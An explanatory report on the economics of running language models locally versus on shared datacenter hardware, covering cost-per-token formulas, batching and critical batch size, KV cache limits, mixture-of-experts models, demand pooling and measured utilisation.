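# Local versus Shared Datacenter Inference: Utilisation, Hardware Cost and Energy

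## What is being compared, and how the cost of a token is calculated

Inference is the running of a trained language model to produce output. Each chatbot reply, and each program an AI assistant writes, takes machine time and electricity. Most people use a model through a company's website or app, on machines they share with many other customers. But developers also publish models that anyone can download, so a user can instead buy a suitable computer and run a model on hardware that only they use. The same text can cost very different amounts by these two routes. Much of the difference comes from how fully each machine's owner can use its capacity, because the hardware costs the same whether it is working or idle.

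Sean Goedecke's blog post *No, local models will not win* argues that most inference will always happen in datacenters, for two reasons. People choose the strongest model they can afford, and the strongest models are far too big for a personal machine. Datacenters also have a cost advantage because one chip can work for hundreds of users at once, and Goedecke roughly estimates that a local machine uses about thirty times the resources to run the same model. *Intelligence per Watt*, by Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues at Stanford University (2025), compares the present with the decades in which computing moved from mainframes to personal computers, and argues that small models on personal devices can take over a substantial part of the demand. Server vendors recommend that organisations with heavy use run a server in their own building. ITPro's *5 key reasons on-premises generative AI outperforms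 the public cloud*, which Dell sponsored, advertises savings of up to 63%. Goedecke and the Stanford group disagree mainly about whether a smaller model will be good enough for most users. Goedecke's cost argument is separate from that disagreement because it compares the same model on both machines.

### Tokens, models and chips

Language models handle text as tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that 100 tokens make about 75 English words. The ratio varies between languages, and two models may divide the same sentence differently. Some models also generate hidden reasoning before the visible answer, and OpenAI bills for those tokens as output. The token is therefore an awkward unit for comparing different models, but it works well for comparing one model on two machines. Gschwind's *AI: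 It's All About Inference Now* describes dollars per token as an increasingly common measure of affordability.

A model consists mainly of its weights, usually billions of numbers that are set during training and determine how the model responds to an input. At two bytes per weight, a common precision, a model with 8 billion weights fills 16 gigabytes of memory and one with 70 billion fills 140. Developers can store each weight in fewer bits to save memory, at some risk to accuracy. Stanford HAI's *What is an Open-Weight Model?* describes an open-weight model as one that anyone can download, run on their own computer and modify. Users can choose between an owned machine and a shared one only with these models. A closed model is available only through the company that holds the weights or one of its partners.

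Most inference runs on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that do many simple calculations in parallel. The model's weights are stored in memory beside the arithmetic units, and the maximum rate at which the chip can read them is its memory bandwidth. Between 2012 and 2022, the speed of NVIDIA's GPUs at one standard kind of arithmetic rose 80-fold, while their bandwidth rose only 17-fold, according to *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026).

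Each request passes through two phases, prefill and decode. In prefill, the model processes the whole input, many tokens at once, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy. In decode, it writes the output one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before, and the chip must read weights from memory again at every step. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that with a single request, the chip uses what it has read for just one token, and the arithmetic units are idle while it reads. A machine can also decode for several requests in the same step, and the number of requests is the batch size. The machine stores intermediate results for all the tokens it has already processed in the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to compute them again. The cache grows with the length of the input and output, and each request in a batch needs its own.

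### Four ways to get the same token

A user who wants output from an open-weight model has four broad options.

| Arrangement | What the user pays for | Who pays for idle time |
|---|---|---|
| Personal device | A laptop, desktop or home server, and its electricity | The user |
| An organisation's own server | The server, power, cooling and staff time | The organisation |
| Rented dedicated GPU | A datacenter chip by the hour or second, for one customer alone | The customer, for as long as the rental runs |
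| Shared service | Tokens, or a subscription | The provider, who has to recover it through the price |

Local inference here means running a model on a personal device or an organisation's own server, which the user or the user's employer owns and does not share with outsiders.

People often call both a rented GPU and a shared service "the cloud", and the standard definition covers both. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), written for the US standards agency, includes services that provide raw processing power on which customers can install any software, and services that provide a finished application. It also allows for a private cloud that one organisation owns and keeps on its own premises. A comparison of "local" with "cloud" may therefore concern almost any pair of rows in the table. "Self-hosted" is also ambiguous. The cost model in *From Hype to ROI*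 (2026) uses the word for GPUs that a company rents by the hour, but many readers would take it to mean a machine the company has bought.

The cost of a token depends on who pays for the hardware when no requests are coming in. The company Fireworks AI sells both shared and dedicated datacenter access. Its *Serverless Overview* describes the shared service, in which many customers use the same machines and each pays by the token. For a dedicated GPU, according to its *Billing & scaling*, the company charges by the second, even when the customer sends nothing. By default, the system switches a dedicated deployment off when traffic stops, so the customer can avoid much of the cost of empty hours. But while the deployment is running, the customer pays for the whole chip, even if a single request occupies a chip that could have handled a hundred.

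### The cost formula

In accounting, a capital expense is a one-time payment for something that lasts for years, such as a GPU. Operating expenses are recurring, and include electricity, repairs, wages and the rent on somebody else's GPU. Spreading the purchase price over the machine's useful life makes it comparable with rent. *Running LLMs locally vs paying for an API* (Copes, 2026) does this for the RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, and calculates that $1,800 over three years is $50 a month.

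A different division matters more for the cost of a token, however. Some costs stay the same however many tokens the machine produces, and others rise with every token. Rent is an operating expense, but for as long as the rental runs it is just as fixed as the yearly share of a purchase price. Separating fixed costs from marginal ones gives

c = A/(uQ) + e

where c is the cost of one token, A is the fixed cost of the machine per year, Q is the number of tokens it would produce in a year at full load, u is utilisation (the share of Q that it really produces), and e is the cost of the extra energy for one more token. The product uQ is simply the year's actual output.

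In Copes's example, the user generates 500,000 tokens a day at 40 tokens a second, which takes about three and a half hours. Electricity costs $8.60 a month. About $1.90 of that is for hours when the card is on but idle, and it belongs in A because it does not depend on the number of tokens. A is then about $623 a year and uQ is about 180 million tokens, so the fixed cost is $3.46 per million tokens. The remaining electricity makes e about $0.44 per million, for a total of $3.90. Doubling the number of tokens would halve the fixed cost per million and leave e unchanged.

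The customer of a shared service has no A, and c is just the price. The provider's cost follows the same formula, with its own values of A, u, Q and e, and its price has to cover that cost.

### Two ways to waste a machine

A machine can fall short of full load because it is idle for many hours, or because it handles too few requests while it is busy. Duty cycle is the share of hours the machine spends doing inference. Batch fill is its throughput while busy, as a share of its throughput at full batch size. Utilisation is duty cycle multiplied by batch fill.

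Suppose a machine has fixed costs of $1,000 a year and can produce 10 billion tokens a year. At full load, the fixed cost is $0.10 per million tokens. If its owner keeps it busy for 10% of the hours, at 20% batch fill, then u = 0.10 × 0.20 = 2%, output falls to 200 million tokens, and the fixed cost rises to $5 per million. The owner could halve that cost by using the machine for twice as many hours, perhaps with overnight jobs, or by running twice as much work at once in the same hours.

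Published comparisons often assume a value for u without measuring it. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) assumes eight hours of operation a day on twenty days a month. This duty cycle of about 22% seems reasonable for an office, but the calculation also assumes full throughput throughout those hours. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) starts from a server with eight NVIDIA B300 GPUs that costs $1.013 million over five years, including power and maintenance, or about 38 cents a minute. It divides this cost by the throughput in its tests, as if the server were always busy, and warns that the true cost per token will be higher where demand is low or comes in bursts. If the server had work only during the 160 hours a month assumed in the other study, the cost per token would be about four and a half times as high, less any savings on electricity while it was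 idle.

*Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (Patil, 2026) measured the effect of load directly. Its main example is Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion weights, running on an H100 datacenter GPU at a rental price of $6.98 an hour. Each request had 512 input tokens and 256 output tokens. Requests arrived at random times, and Patil raised their average rate in steps. In the table, utilisation is throughput as a share of the highest throughput in the experiment.

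| Requests per second | Cost per million output tokens | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7.60 | 4% |
| 5 | $1.54 | 20% |
| 10 | $0.79 | 39% |
| 25 | $0.37 | 85% |
| 100 | $0.31 | 100% |

The cost at one request per second was 24 times the cost at full load, on the same chip with the same model. At that rate nearly every request finished within two seconds, so on average fewer than two were in progress. The chip was therefore busy most of the time, and most of the loss came from low batch fill. An operator could easily miss this because the "utilisation" reading in NVIDIA's monitoring tool measures the share of time in which any program is running on the chip. Patil points out that this reading can be high with a single request.

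The experiment also shows that Q is less definite than it appears in the formula, because full load depends on how long users are willing to wait. At 100 requests per second, the typical user waited more than two and a half seconds for the first token because requests were queueing. Patil then required 99% of requests to receive their first token within 0.3 seconds, with a similar limit on the pace of later tokens. The highest tested load that met this standard was 25 requests per second, at $0.37 per million tokens instead of $0.31. For a larger model, Mixtral 8x7B, the same standard nearly doubled the cost. A fair comparison therefore has to hold both machines to the same waiting time and count their tokens in the same way. Patil divides the whole cost by output tokens alone, although the chip spends part of its time on the input.

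The formula also simplifies e by treating it as a constant. Goedecke writes that inference takes essentially the same time, and involves essentially the same power and heat, for hundreds of users together as for one. If that is even roughly right, a machine with one user uses far more energy per token than a machine with a full batch. Low batch fill would then raise both terms of the formula, while idle hours raise only the fixed term.

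## Why a single user leaves most of a chip's capacity unused

Processing only a few requests at a time is inefficient because the chip reads the model's weights once per decode step, whether it is answering one request or a hundred.

### One decode step

Take a model with P parameters (another word for weights) of b bytes each, on a chip with a memory bandwidth of M bytes per second. Reading every weight once takes Pb/M seconds. For each token, the chip multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two arithmetic operations per weight. A batch of B requests therefore needs 2PB operations, and a chip that performs F operations per second needs 2PB/F seconds for them. Reading and arithmetic can overlap, so the slower of the two sets the length of the step:

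t = max(Pb/M, 2PB/F)

The first term does not contain B. As long as it is the larger one, an extra request adds no time to the step, and the time per token, t/B, falls in proportion to the batch size. Once the arithmetic takes longer than the reading, each extra request lengthens the step and the time per token stays at 2P/F. The two terms are equal at the critical batch size:

B* = bF/(2M)

The model's size cancels, so B* depends only on the chip and the precision of the weights. B* is also the largest factor by which batching can increase throughput. A lone request takes Pb/M seconds per token and a full batch takes 2P/F seconds per token, so the ratio is again bF/(2M).

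NVIDIA lists its current datacenter chip, the Rubin GPU, at 4,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second and 19.2 terabytes per second of bandwidth. At two bytes per weight, B* is 4,000/19.2, or about 208. The company's DGX Spark is a desktop machine with 128 gigabytes of memory and 273 gigabytes per second of bandwidth. StorageReview's *NVIDIA DGX Spark Review* measured 99.8 trillion 16-bit operations per second on it, so its B* is about 366. The table adds other precisions and Blackwell Ultra, the datacenter generation before Rubin, using figures from Glenn Lockwood's website. The Spark's 4-bit speed comes from a test that a user posted on NVIDIA's developer forum, *GB10 really does hit ~1 PFLOP NVFP4 (2:4 sparse)*.

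| Critical batch size | 16-bit weights | 8-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin GPU (datacenter) | 208 | 456 | 456 |
| Blackwell Ultra GPU (datacenter) | 313 | 313 | 469 |
| DGX Spark (desktop) | 366 | 380 | 468 |

The datacenter rows use peak specifications and the Spark row uses measured speeds, so small differences between them mean little. The desktop Spark needs about as large a batch as the datacenter chips because its arithmetic and memory are both far slower than Rubin's. A single user leaves more than 99% of the arithmetic capacity idle on either the Spark or Rubin, so buying a smaller chip does not fix the problem.

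Reiner Pope, who runs the chip startup MatX, derives the same result in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Reiner Pope* and puts the hardware ratio at around 300 for most GPUs. *LIMINAL* (2025), which models decoding on a range of chip designs, also finds that small batches use 1% or less of the arithmetic capacity. Real software may reach the limit at smaller batches than the formula implies. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) compared how busy an H100's arithmetic and memory units were during decode. At the batch sizes tested, all eight or fewer, memory was always the busier of the two in the main matrix multiplications. A linear extrapolation put the crossover at 25 to 49 requests, although the chip's specifications imply 214. This is only weak evidence against the higher figure, because the extrapolation is long and a busy arithmetic unit is not necessarily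 doing useful work.

### A test on a desktop machine

The most thorough test of these ideas on local hardware is *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (Bhimani, Escobar and colleagues, University of Delaware, 2026). The team ran 17 checkpoints, each a single model at a single precision, on one DGX Spark or on two linked together. The models had between 8 and 235 billion parameters. A client program kept a fixed number of requests in progress, from 1 to 64, by sending a new one whenever another finished. At every setting, the team launched the server afresh three times and measured for at least ten minutes each time. Requests averaged 2,670 input tokens and 256 output tokens. Throughput typically varied by 0.4% between launches.

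With one request in progress, the formula reduces to Pb/M, the time needed to read the weights once. At 16 bits, Llama 3.1 8B has 15 GiB of weights (a GiB is about 7% more than a gigabyte). Reading them at 273 gigabytes per second takes 59 milliseconds, and the measured gap between tokens was 72 milliseconds. The table shows the same comparison for other dense models, which use all their parameters for every token.

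| Model and precision | Weights | Time to read them once | Measured time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 16-bit | 15.0 GiB | 59 ms | 72 ms |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8-bit | 8.5 GiB | 33 ms | 41 ms |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 4-bit | 5.7 GiB | 22 ms | 26 ms |
| Qwen3.6-27B, 16-bit | 50.2 GiB | 197 ms | 229 ms |
| Gemma 4 31B, 4-bit | 30.1 GiB | 118 ms | 150 ms |

For dense models on one Spark, Bhimani and colleagues found decode times 12% to 27% above the floor. The first half of the formula therefore estimates decode time well, and a single user's speed depends almost entirely on how many bytes the machine has to read.

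Running 64 requests at once instead of one raised a single Spark's throughput by 3.7 to 15 times, depending on the checkpoint. In the cost formula, someone who keeps a Spark busy with one request at a time therefore gets a batch fill of roughly 7% to 27%. GPU power rose only 1.2 to 1.8 times, so the energy per token fell by at least half, and sometimes by much more. This fits Goedecke's remark that a batch draws about the same power as a single request, though the increase is not negligible. The lowest energy use was 0.17 joules per output token, for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 26B, both at 4 bits. These power and energy figures cover only the GPU, not the processor, networking or power supply. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) found the same pattern on datacenter GPUs, where energy per token fell 3.2-fold as load rose.

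A gain of 15 times is still far below 366. By the simple formula, the step for Llama 3.1 8B at 16 bits should have stayed near 59 milliseconds up to 64 requests, at which point the machine should have produced about 1,000 tokens a second. Its throughput peaked at 131 tokens a second, with 32 requests in progress.

Part of the shortfall comes from the workload. The formula covers only decode, but the benchmark had about ten input tokens for every output token. Batching does little for prefill, which uses the arithmetic units well even for one request. Qwen3.6-27B at 4 bits peaked at 81 output tokens per second, so the machine was also processing about 850 input tokens per second. Its prefill rate with a single request was 1,129 input tokens per second, so prefill alone must have taken roughly three-quarters of the machine's time. A workload with short questions and long answers would gain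 more from batching.

### What limits the batch

The formula also omits the requests' KV caches, which the chip has to read at every step along with the weights. With a context of L tokens per request and K bytes of cache per token, the reading time becomes (Pb + BLK)/M. A larger batch spreads the time spent reading weights over more tokens, but each request still has its own cache to read. Each token therefore needs at least LK/M seconds of reading time, however large the batch, and batching can speed up decoding by at most a factor of 1 + Pb/(LK).

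Llama 3.1 8B's published dimensions imply about 131 kilobytes of cache per token at 16 bits. With 4,000 tokens of context, each request adds 0.52 gigabytes of cache to the 16.1 gigabytes of weights, and batching can raise throughput by at most a factor of 32. With 32,000 tokens, that limit falls to about 5. The limit does not depend on memory bandwidth, so it is the same on a desktop and in a datacenter. Someone who always works with very long contexts therefore loses less throughput by running the model alone, at least with a model of this design.

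Newer model designs shrink the cache. On one Spark, the 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B left room to cache 164 requests of 8,704 tokens each. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, whose weights take three times as much memory, left room for 899. *LIMINAL* finds a few cases in which a large batch of short requests keeps the arithmetic units fully busy, but such cases become rarer as context grows.

*Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) identifies two limits on batch size, memory capacity and the waiting time that users will accept. Waiting time was the limit in the Delaware benchmark, since the caches never filled more than 68% of the space set aside for them. For Llama 3.1 8B at 16 bits, the gap between tokens grew from 72 milliseconds with one request to 521 milliseconds with 64. That slowed the text from about ten words a second, which is faster than most people read, to about one and a half.

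Bhimani and colleagues also counted how many requests per second met a standard for interactive use, which required a first token within three seconds and an average gap of no more than 100 milliseconds between tokens after that. With 64 requests in progress, none met the standard, for any checkpoint, on one machine or two. The best rate for Llama 3.1 8B at 16 bits on one Spark was 0.18 requests per second. At 256 tokens each, that is about 46 tokens per second, compared with 13 for a lone user and a peak of 131. Meeting the standard therefore reduces the gain from batching in this case from a factor of about 10 to about 3.5. Qwen3.6-27B at 16 bits missed the standard even with a single request.

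The Spark and a Rubin GPU have similar critical batch sizes (B*), but only the Rubin, a datacenter chip, can get close to its own at a speed people will tolerate. In 100 milliseconds the Spark can read at most 27 gigabytes. After the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, that leaves 11 gigabytes for caches, enough for about 21 requests of 4,000 tokens. Reading all of the Spark's memory once would take nearly half a second. A Rubin GPU can read all 288 gigabytes of its memory in 15 milliseconds. Pope explains that a datacenter step typically takes about 20 milliseconds because the chip needs roughly that long to read its whole memory once, and a longer step would only mean reading the same data again. An operator can therefore fill such a chip with requests and still give each of them 50 tokens a second.

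Providers can choose how to balance speed against cost. In Pope's account, a new batch starts every 20 milliseconds with whatever requests are ready, even if it isn't full, so a request waits at most 20 milliseconds to join one. Faster service requires smaller batches, which leave fewer users to share the cost of each step. In the interview, Patel mentions fast modes that deliver tokens 2.5 times as fast for six times the price. *The Economics of LLM Inference*, by the blogger mlechner, reports a similar speed-up on Anthropic's Claude for three times the price. In both cases, the price rises more than the speed. A lone user of a local machine is limited to small batches, even when they don't need fast responses.

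### Why mixture-of-experts models need larger batches

Many of the strongest open-weight models are mixture-of-experts models. Large parts of the network are divided into separate blocks called experts, and a small routing layer picks a few of them for each token. Because only those few are used, the model can be very large while the arithmetic per token stays low.

Batching works less well here because different tokens need different experts. If each token uses k of N experts, picked evenly, then a batch of B tokens uses on average

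N(1 − (1 − k/N)^B)

of them. Oncescu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunistic Expert Activation*, work this out for the Qwen3 models, in which each token uses 8 of 128 experts. A batch of 16 tokens needs about 82 experts, ten times as many as a single token. The chip therefore produces 16 times as many tokens but has to read ten times as many expert weights to do so, and the reading per token falls by only about a third.

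Once a batch is large enough to use almost every expert, extra tokens require little additional reading of weights. But each expert still processes only k/N of the batch, so the number of requests needed to keep the arithmetic units busy grows by a factor of N/k. Oncescu and colleagues estimate that Qwen3 needs about 1,600. For DeepSeek's models, Pope multiplies the ratio of 300 by 8 to get two to three thousand requests. That may be too low, because the parameter counts Pope gives for DeepSeek V3, 37 billion in use out of about 700 billion, imply a factor of 19 and a batch of nearly 6,000. In *The economics of speculative decoding*, Finn calculates more than 10,000 for the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash. *Cost-Aware cHBM-Array Accelerator for LLM Decoding* (2026) measured the effect by profiling OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b on an H100, and found that the chip's arithmetic units stayed below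 16% use until each expert received enough tokens.

Pope also remarks that serving users one at a time can cost a thousand times as much as batching them. This looks too high for mixture-of-experts models, because in the lecture's equations the chip reads every weight at every step, even for one request, while a single token needs only its own experts. If the reading time counts only those experts, the largest possible gain from batching is bF/(2M), a few hundred, as for a dense model, although reaching it takes many more requests.

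A lone user gets faster output from a sparse mixture-of-experts model than from a dense model of similar size. On one Spark at 16 bits, the sparse Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters per token, wrote a token every 34 milliseconds, while the dense Qwen3.6-27B took 229. The sparse model was nearly seven times as fast for one user but only 2.4 times as fast at peak load. Going by these latencies, batching raised the dense model's output about 15-fold and the sparse model's only about fivefold, so a lone user of the sparse model leaves less throughput unused. That user wastes memory instead, because the machine has to hold all the experts although each token needs only a few.

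The largest models need more memory than any one chip has. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek V3 takes up about 700 gigabytes, more than two Rubin GPUs can hold. Pope describes the usual solution, giving each GPU its own experts. In a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs, an operator can use 64 and put four of DeepSeek's 256 experts on each. Every GPU then reads only its own four experts and applies them to tokens from all the requests in the rack, so the batch for each expert can be large. The tokens have to travel between GPUs at every layer, and links inside a rack are about eight times as fast as links between racks, so operators try to keep each layer within one rack. They need thousands of simultaneous requests to fill the rack. With 2,000 requests and 64 steps a second, Pope calculates a throughput of 128,000 tokens per second.

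Goedecke, in *Why DeepSeek is cheap at scale but expensive to run locally*, describes another reason GPUs sit idle when running large models. Operators often give each GPU a different group of layers, and tokens pass through the GPUs in turn. If there are too few tokens in the pipeline, some GPUs sit idle. Bhimani and colleagues saw this with two Sparks. When each machine held half the layers, a single request went no faster than on one Spark, because one machine always waited for the other. When they split every layer across both machines, the time per token fell to between 52% and 73% of the original. Peak throughput rose to a median of only 1.59 times the original with twice the hardware, and each token took more GPU energy. The second machine did make larger models possible. Qwen3-235B, whose weights take up 130 GiB even at 4 bits, ran only on the pair.

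### What a lone user can do instead

The easiest step is to store the weights in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cut the time per token on one Spark by 60% to 65% for all three models that Bhimani and colleagues tested this way. That is a bigger improvement than adding a second Spark gave at 16 bits, and it needs no extra hardware, although they did not check whether the answers got worse. But it does little for utilisation, because a provider can use the same 4-bit model, and the critical batch size does not shrink on chips with fast 4-bit arithmetic. For Llama 3.1 8B, peak throughput rose by about the same factor as single-user speed, so a single user still got only about a tenth of peak throughput. For Qwen3.6-27B, the gap narrowed from about 15 times to 7, but mainly because the 4-bit version handled prefill slowly and gained little under load.

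Speculative decoding uses the idle arithmetic capacity. A small, fast draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks all the guesses in a single step, which requires reading hardly more data than writing one token does. The main model keeps only the guesses before the first wrong one, so the quality of the output does not change. Finn gives the expected number of tokens per step as (1 − α^(γ+1))/(1 − α), where γ is the number of guesses and α is the chance that each one is right. With four guesses and α at 75%, a step yields about three tokens. Each extra guess adds less, and at this accuracy the yield cannot exceed four tokens per step. A threefold gain is optimistic, because the draft model also takes some time and later guesses are less reliable in practice.

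Speculative decoding helps a single user less with mixture-of-experts models, which most need large batches, than with dense models. When a mixture-of-experts model handles a single request, each guessed token brings in experts of its own. Finn estimates that for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a guess takes about 85% as much work in the expert layers as a token the model writes normally. In some settings with small batches, it is better not to guess at all.

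One user's requests can share a batch if the user has several answers in progress at once, for example by running several agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to carry out a task. Goedecke writes that tokens from the same user cannot share a batch, because each token depends on the ones before it, but that is true only within one answer. Batching works the same whether eight requests come from one person or eight, though how many requests such a user really generates is a separate question. *SiliconBench* (2026) ran a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on a DGX Spark. With vLLM, server software built for batching, 8 simultaneous chat requests produced 6.1 times as many tokens per second as one, and 16 produced 7.7 times as many. With agent-style prompts, the figures were 3.7 and 4.3. The gains were much smaller with llama.cpp, which is popular on personal computers. For chat, 16 requests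 produced only 2.0 times as many tokens per second as one, and for agent prompts 1.4 times as many.

Parallel requests and speculative decoding both use the chip's spare arithmetic capacity, and there is enough for both. Eight agents with four guesses each require the chip to process 40 tokens per step, about a ninth of the Spark's critical batch size for a 16-bit dense model. If each agent generated three tokens per step, the machine would produce 24 tokens each time it read the weights. This is an upper bound because it leaves out prefill, the draft model and the eight KV caches, and it applies only while all eight agents have work to do.

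## How pooling many users smooths demand, and how busy machines are in practice

A batch fills only when enough requests arrive at about the same time. The owner of a machine has to buy enough capacity for the busiest moments, because users have to wait when the machine is full. But the owner can spread the cost only over the tokens users request, which depend on average demand. Utilisation can therefore be high only if peak demand is close to the average. Serving many users brings the two closer because their busy moments rarely all coincide.

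### The pooling calculation

Suppose each user needs one unit of capacity, such as one place in a batch, 5% of the time, or 24 minutes of waiting for output in an eight-hour working day. Suppose also that each user's activity is independent of everyone else's, and that the owner wants to meet all demand 99% of the time.

A single user needs a whole unit and uses it 5% of the time, so utilisation is 5%. For N users who are each active with probability p, the number active at any moment has a mean of Np and a standard deviation (a measure of its typical distance from the mean) of √(Np(1 − p)). When N is large, this number roughly follows the bell-shaped normal curve, on which 99% of outcomes lie below the mean plus 2.33 standard deviations. The owner therefore needs a capacity of

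C = Np + 2.33√(Np(1 − p))

and utilisation is Np/C.

| Users | Average demand | Capacity needed | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 5% |
| 100 | 5 | 10.1 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 66.1 | 76% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 550.8 | 91% |

Going from 100 users to 10,000 multiplies average demand by 100, but the spare capacity needed above the average grows only tenfold, from about 5 units to 51. The normal curve slightly underestimates the capacity that small groups need. An exact calculation for 100 users gives a total capacity of 11 units and a utilisation of about 45%.

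An organisation that wants its own server can turn the formula around and ask how many colleagues have to share it. For a target utilisation u, the answer is

N = 5.43 × ((1 − p)/p) × (u/(1 − u))²

If each person needs the server 5% of the time, reaching 50% utilisation takes about 100 people, 70% takes about 560 and 90% takes more than 8,000. If each person needs it only 1% of the time, reaching 50% takes about 540.

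This assumes that the organisation can buy exactly the capacity it needs, but servers come in fixed sizes. If a server can handle 32 requests at once at an acceptable speed, then by the formula about 430 colleagues could share it, filling 67% of its 32 places on average. A team of 30 would fill only 5%. That team would need only five places, but it probably can't buy a server that size for a sixth of the price, because a machine fast enough for one user usually has room for several more.

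These percentages also apply only during office hours, which make up about 22% of the month. Over the whole month, the server with 430 users would average about 15% and the one with 30 users about 1%. In quiet moments, each request runs faster because the batch is smaller, but the owner still pays for the unused places in the batch.

### When everyone is busy at once

People in one country work and sleep at similar times, which violates the assumption that users are independent. Adding users on the same schedule raises the peak along with the average. If peak demand is twice the mean, a machine that can handle the peak cannot exceed 50% average utilisation, however many people share it. Random variation requires further capacity, so a service with an average of 500 active users in its busiest hour needs about 551 units. If the average over the week is only 250, utilisation is 45%, rather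 than the 91% given by the pooling formula.

Real workloads often have higher peaks than this. *MOLT* (2026) reports that peak load over a week was 1.7 times the mean in recorded requests to a chat service on Microsoft's Azure cloud, 3.0 times for a coding service on Azure, and 4.1 times in a public dataset called BurstGPT. A fixed set of machines large enough for each peak could average at most 59%, 33% and 24% utilisation respectively.

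A provider can smooth demand further by pooling customers from several time zones. Xia, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *SkyLB*, used part of WildChat, a public collection of about a million chatbot conversations, to estimate this effect. In individual regions, the daily peak load was between 2.9 and 33 times the minimum. For five regions combined, it was only 1.29 times the minimum, which would allow an average utilisation of at least 78%. Reserving enough GPUs for the combined peak cost 40.5% less than covering each region's peak separately. Sending a request to another continent adds at most 0.2 seconds, which matters little when a response takes several seconds. In tests of the complete system, which is also designed to keep each conversation near its stored KV cache, the saving was 25%.

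Some real services seem to get this benefit. *FineServe* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.48 billion requests to a global model marketplace and found no pronounced daily cycle in their number. But even an international platform's customers may cluster in a few time zones. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) studied 6.12 billion requests to Chutes, a platform that had about 315,000 users over the year. Traffic followed daily and weekly cycles throughout and was highest in the afternoon and evening, Greenwich time. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) reports a similar daily cycle for a service that hosts open-weight models, with traffic lowest between 6 and 8 in the morning and highest between 3 and 4 in the afternoon.

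Demand also varies from second to second. In the marketplace data, the busiest 5% of seconds carried nearly 9.5% of an hour's requests even for the steadiest group of models. For models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, the share reached 15% to 18% in some hours. A provider can smooth these bursts by briefly delaying some requests, but it cannot delay daytime requests until night.

Pooling also smooths demand less when a few customers are much larger than the rest. *ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined billions of requests to Alibaba Cloud's model service. For one model with 14 billion parameters, 29 of 2,412 clients sent 90% of the requests. If each client switched on and off independently, total demand would fluctuate at least as much as demand from 36 equal clients. Many of the large clients are probably applications with many users of their own, so actual demand is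 smoother than that. But an application's users may all become active at the same time, and an application can also submit a large batch of requests at once. A burst in this model's traffic on a Tuesday night coincided with a peak from a single large client.

Providers can fill quiet hours with work that can wait, which they may sell at a discount. Automated work can help even without a discount if it runs around the clock. Providers can also assign fewer GPUs to a model when demand falls (autoscaling). *SageServe* (2025) used demand forecasts to adjust the number of running model copies in each region, and cut GPU hours by 25% on a week of production traffic with more than 10 million requests.

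Autoscaling still leaves some spare capacity. *MOLT* reports that one platform targets only 60% GPU utilisation by default. Autoscaling also can't keep up with changes in how much memory requests use on each machine, because these happen within seconds and adding capacity takes minutes. A customer who returns a rented GPU saves money, but the datacenter's owner gains only if someone else uses it.

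### Spreading uneven work across many machines

A large service runs many copies of the same model, called instances, each on one or more GPUs. Each request goes to one instance, so some instances can have too much work while others have too little, even when the service has enough capacity in total. This could be a serious problem with coding agents, because some of their sessions are far longer than others.

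In *SMETRIC*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied two Alibaba Cloud clusters that serve a commercial coding-agent product. Each cluster has thousands of AI chips or more. The records cover the busy period from 10:00 to 12:00 on 29 May 2026. In both clusters, the top 25% of sessions used more than 80% of the tokens.

Wang and colleagues replayed the requests in a simulation to find out how evenly a service could spread this work. The simulation had as many instances as the real cluster and sent each new request to the instance with the fewest tokens in progress. For each minute, they divided the load on the busiest instance by the average load, so a perfectly even spread would give a ratio of 1. The median ratio was 1.7 in one cluster and 1.5 in the other, and the ratio stayed below 2.4 in both.

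The load stayed fairly even because so many requests arrived. The first cluster received an average of 43 requests per instance each minute, and the second received 48. When a few long requests occupied one instance, the others could take the short ones. An office with one or two servers and a handful of agents has too few small requests to even out the load this way.

Even so, at a ratio of 1.7, when the busiest instance is at its limit, the average instance is at only 59% of that limit. At a ratio of 1.5, the average is 67%.

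In practice, spreading requests less evenly can also save computation. An agent's next request usually repeats most of the previous one, so an instance that still holds the KV cache from that request can skip most of the prefill. In a test with 32 instances, Alibaba's production scheduler favoured such reuse, and its busiest instance had 3.3 times the average number of requests. A scheduler based only on load reduced the ratio to 1.5, but it had to move far more cached data between machines. Wang and colleagues designed a compromise that raised peak throughput within their latency limits by 9% to 15% over the best alternative.

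### What the measurements show

Published figures for how busy machines are range from under 2% to about 75%, but they measure different things.

The lowest figure comes from a Mac mini used as a home server. Its owner, writing for MPT Solutions, added up the duration of every model request logged over three weeks and found that the machine was doing inference 1.7% of the time. On the busiest day, the figure was 3.45%, and on several days it did none. The log showed about 1,440 requests a day, but nearly all came from a program that checked once a minute whether the server was running. At this rate, the machine does about 146 hours of inference a year. If it lasts three years, the $3,349 purchase price alone comes to about $7.60 per hour of inference.

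The 1.7% is a duty cycle, and batch fill would reduce utilisation further. If batch fill resembled the 7% to 27% that a single user gets on a DGX Spark, the Mac mini's utilisation would be between 0.1% and 0.5%. One hobbyist's log over three weeks cannot represent all local machines, and the owner calls it the weakest possible case for buying hardware. But the gain from sharing could be large at this level of use. If 300 owners with this duty cycle pooled their demand, and were busy independently of one another, 11 machines could meet that demand 99% of the time, even without batching.

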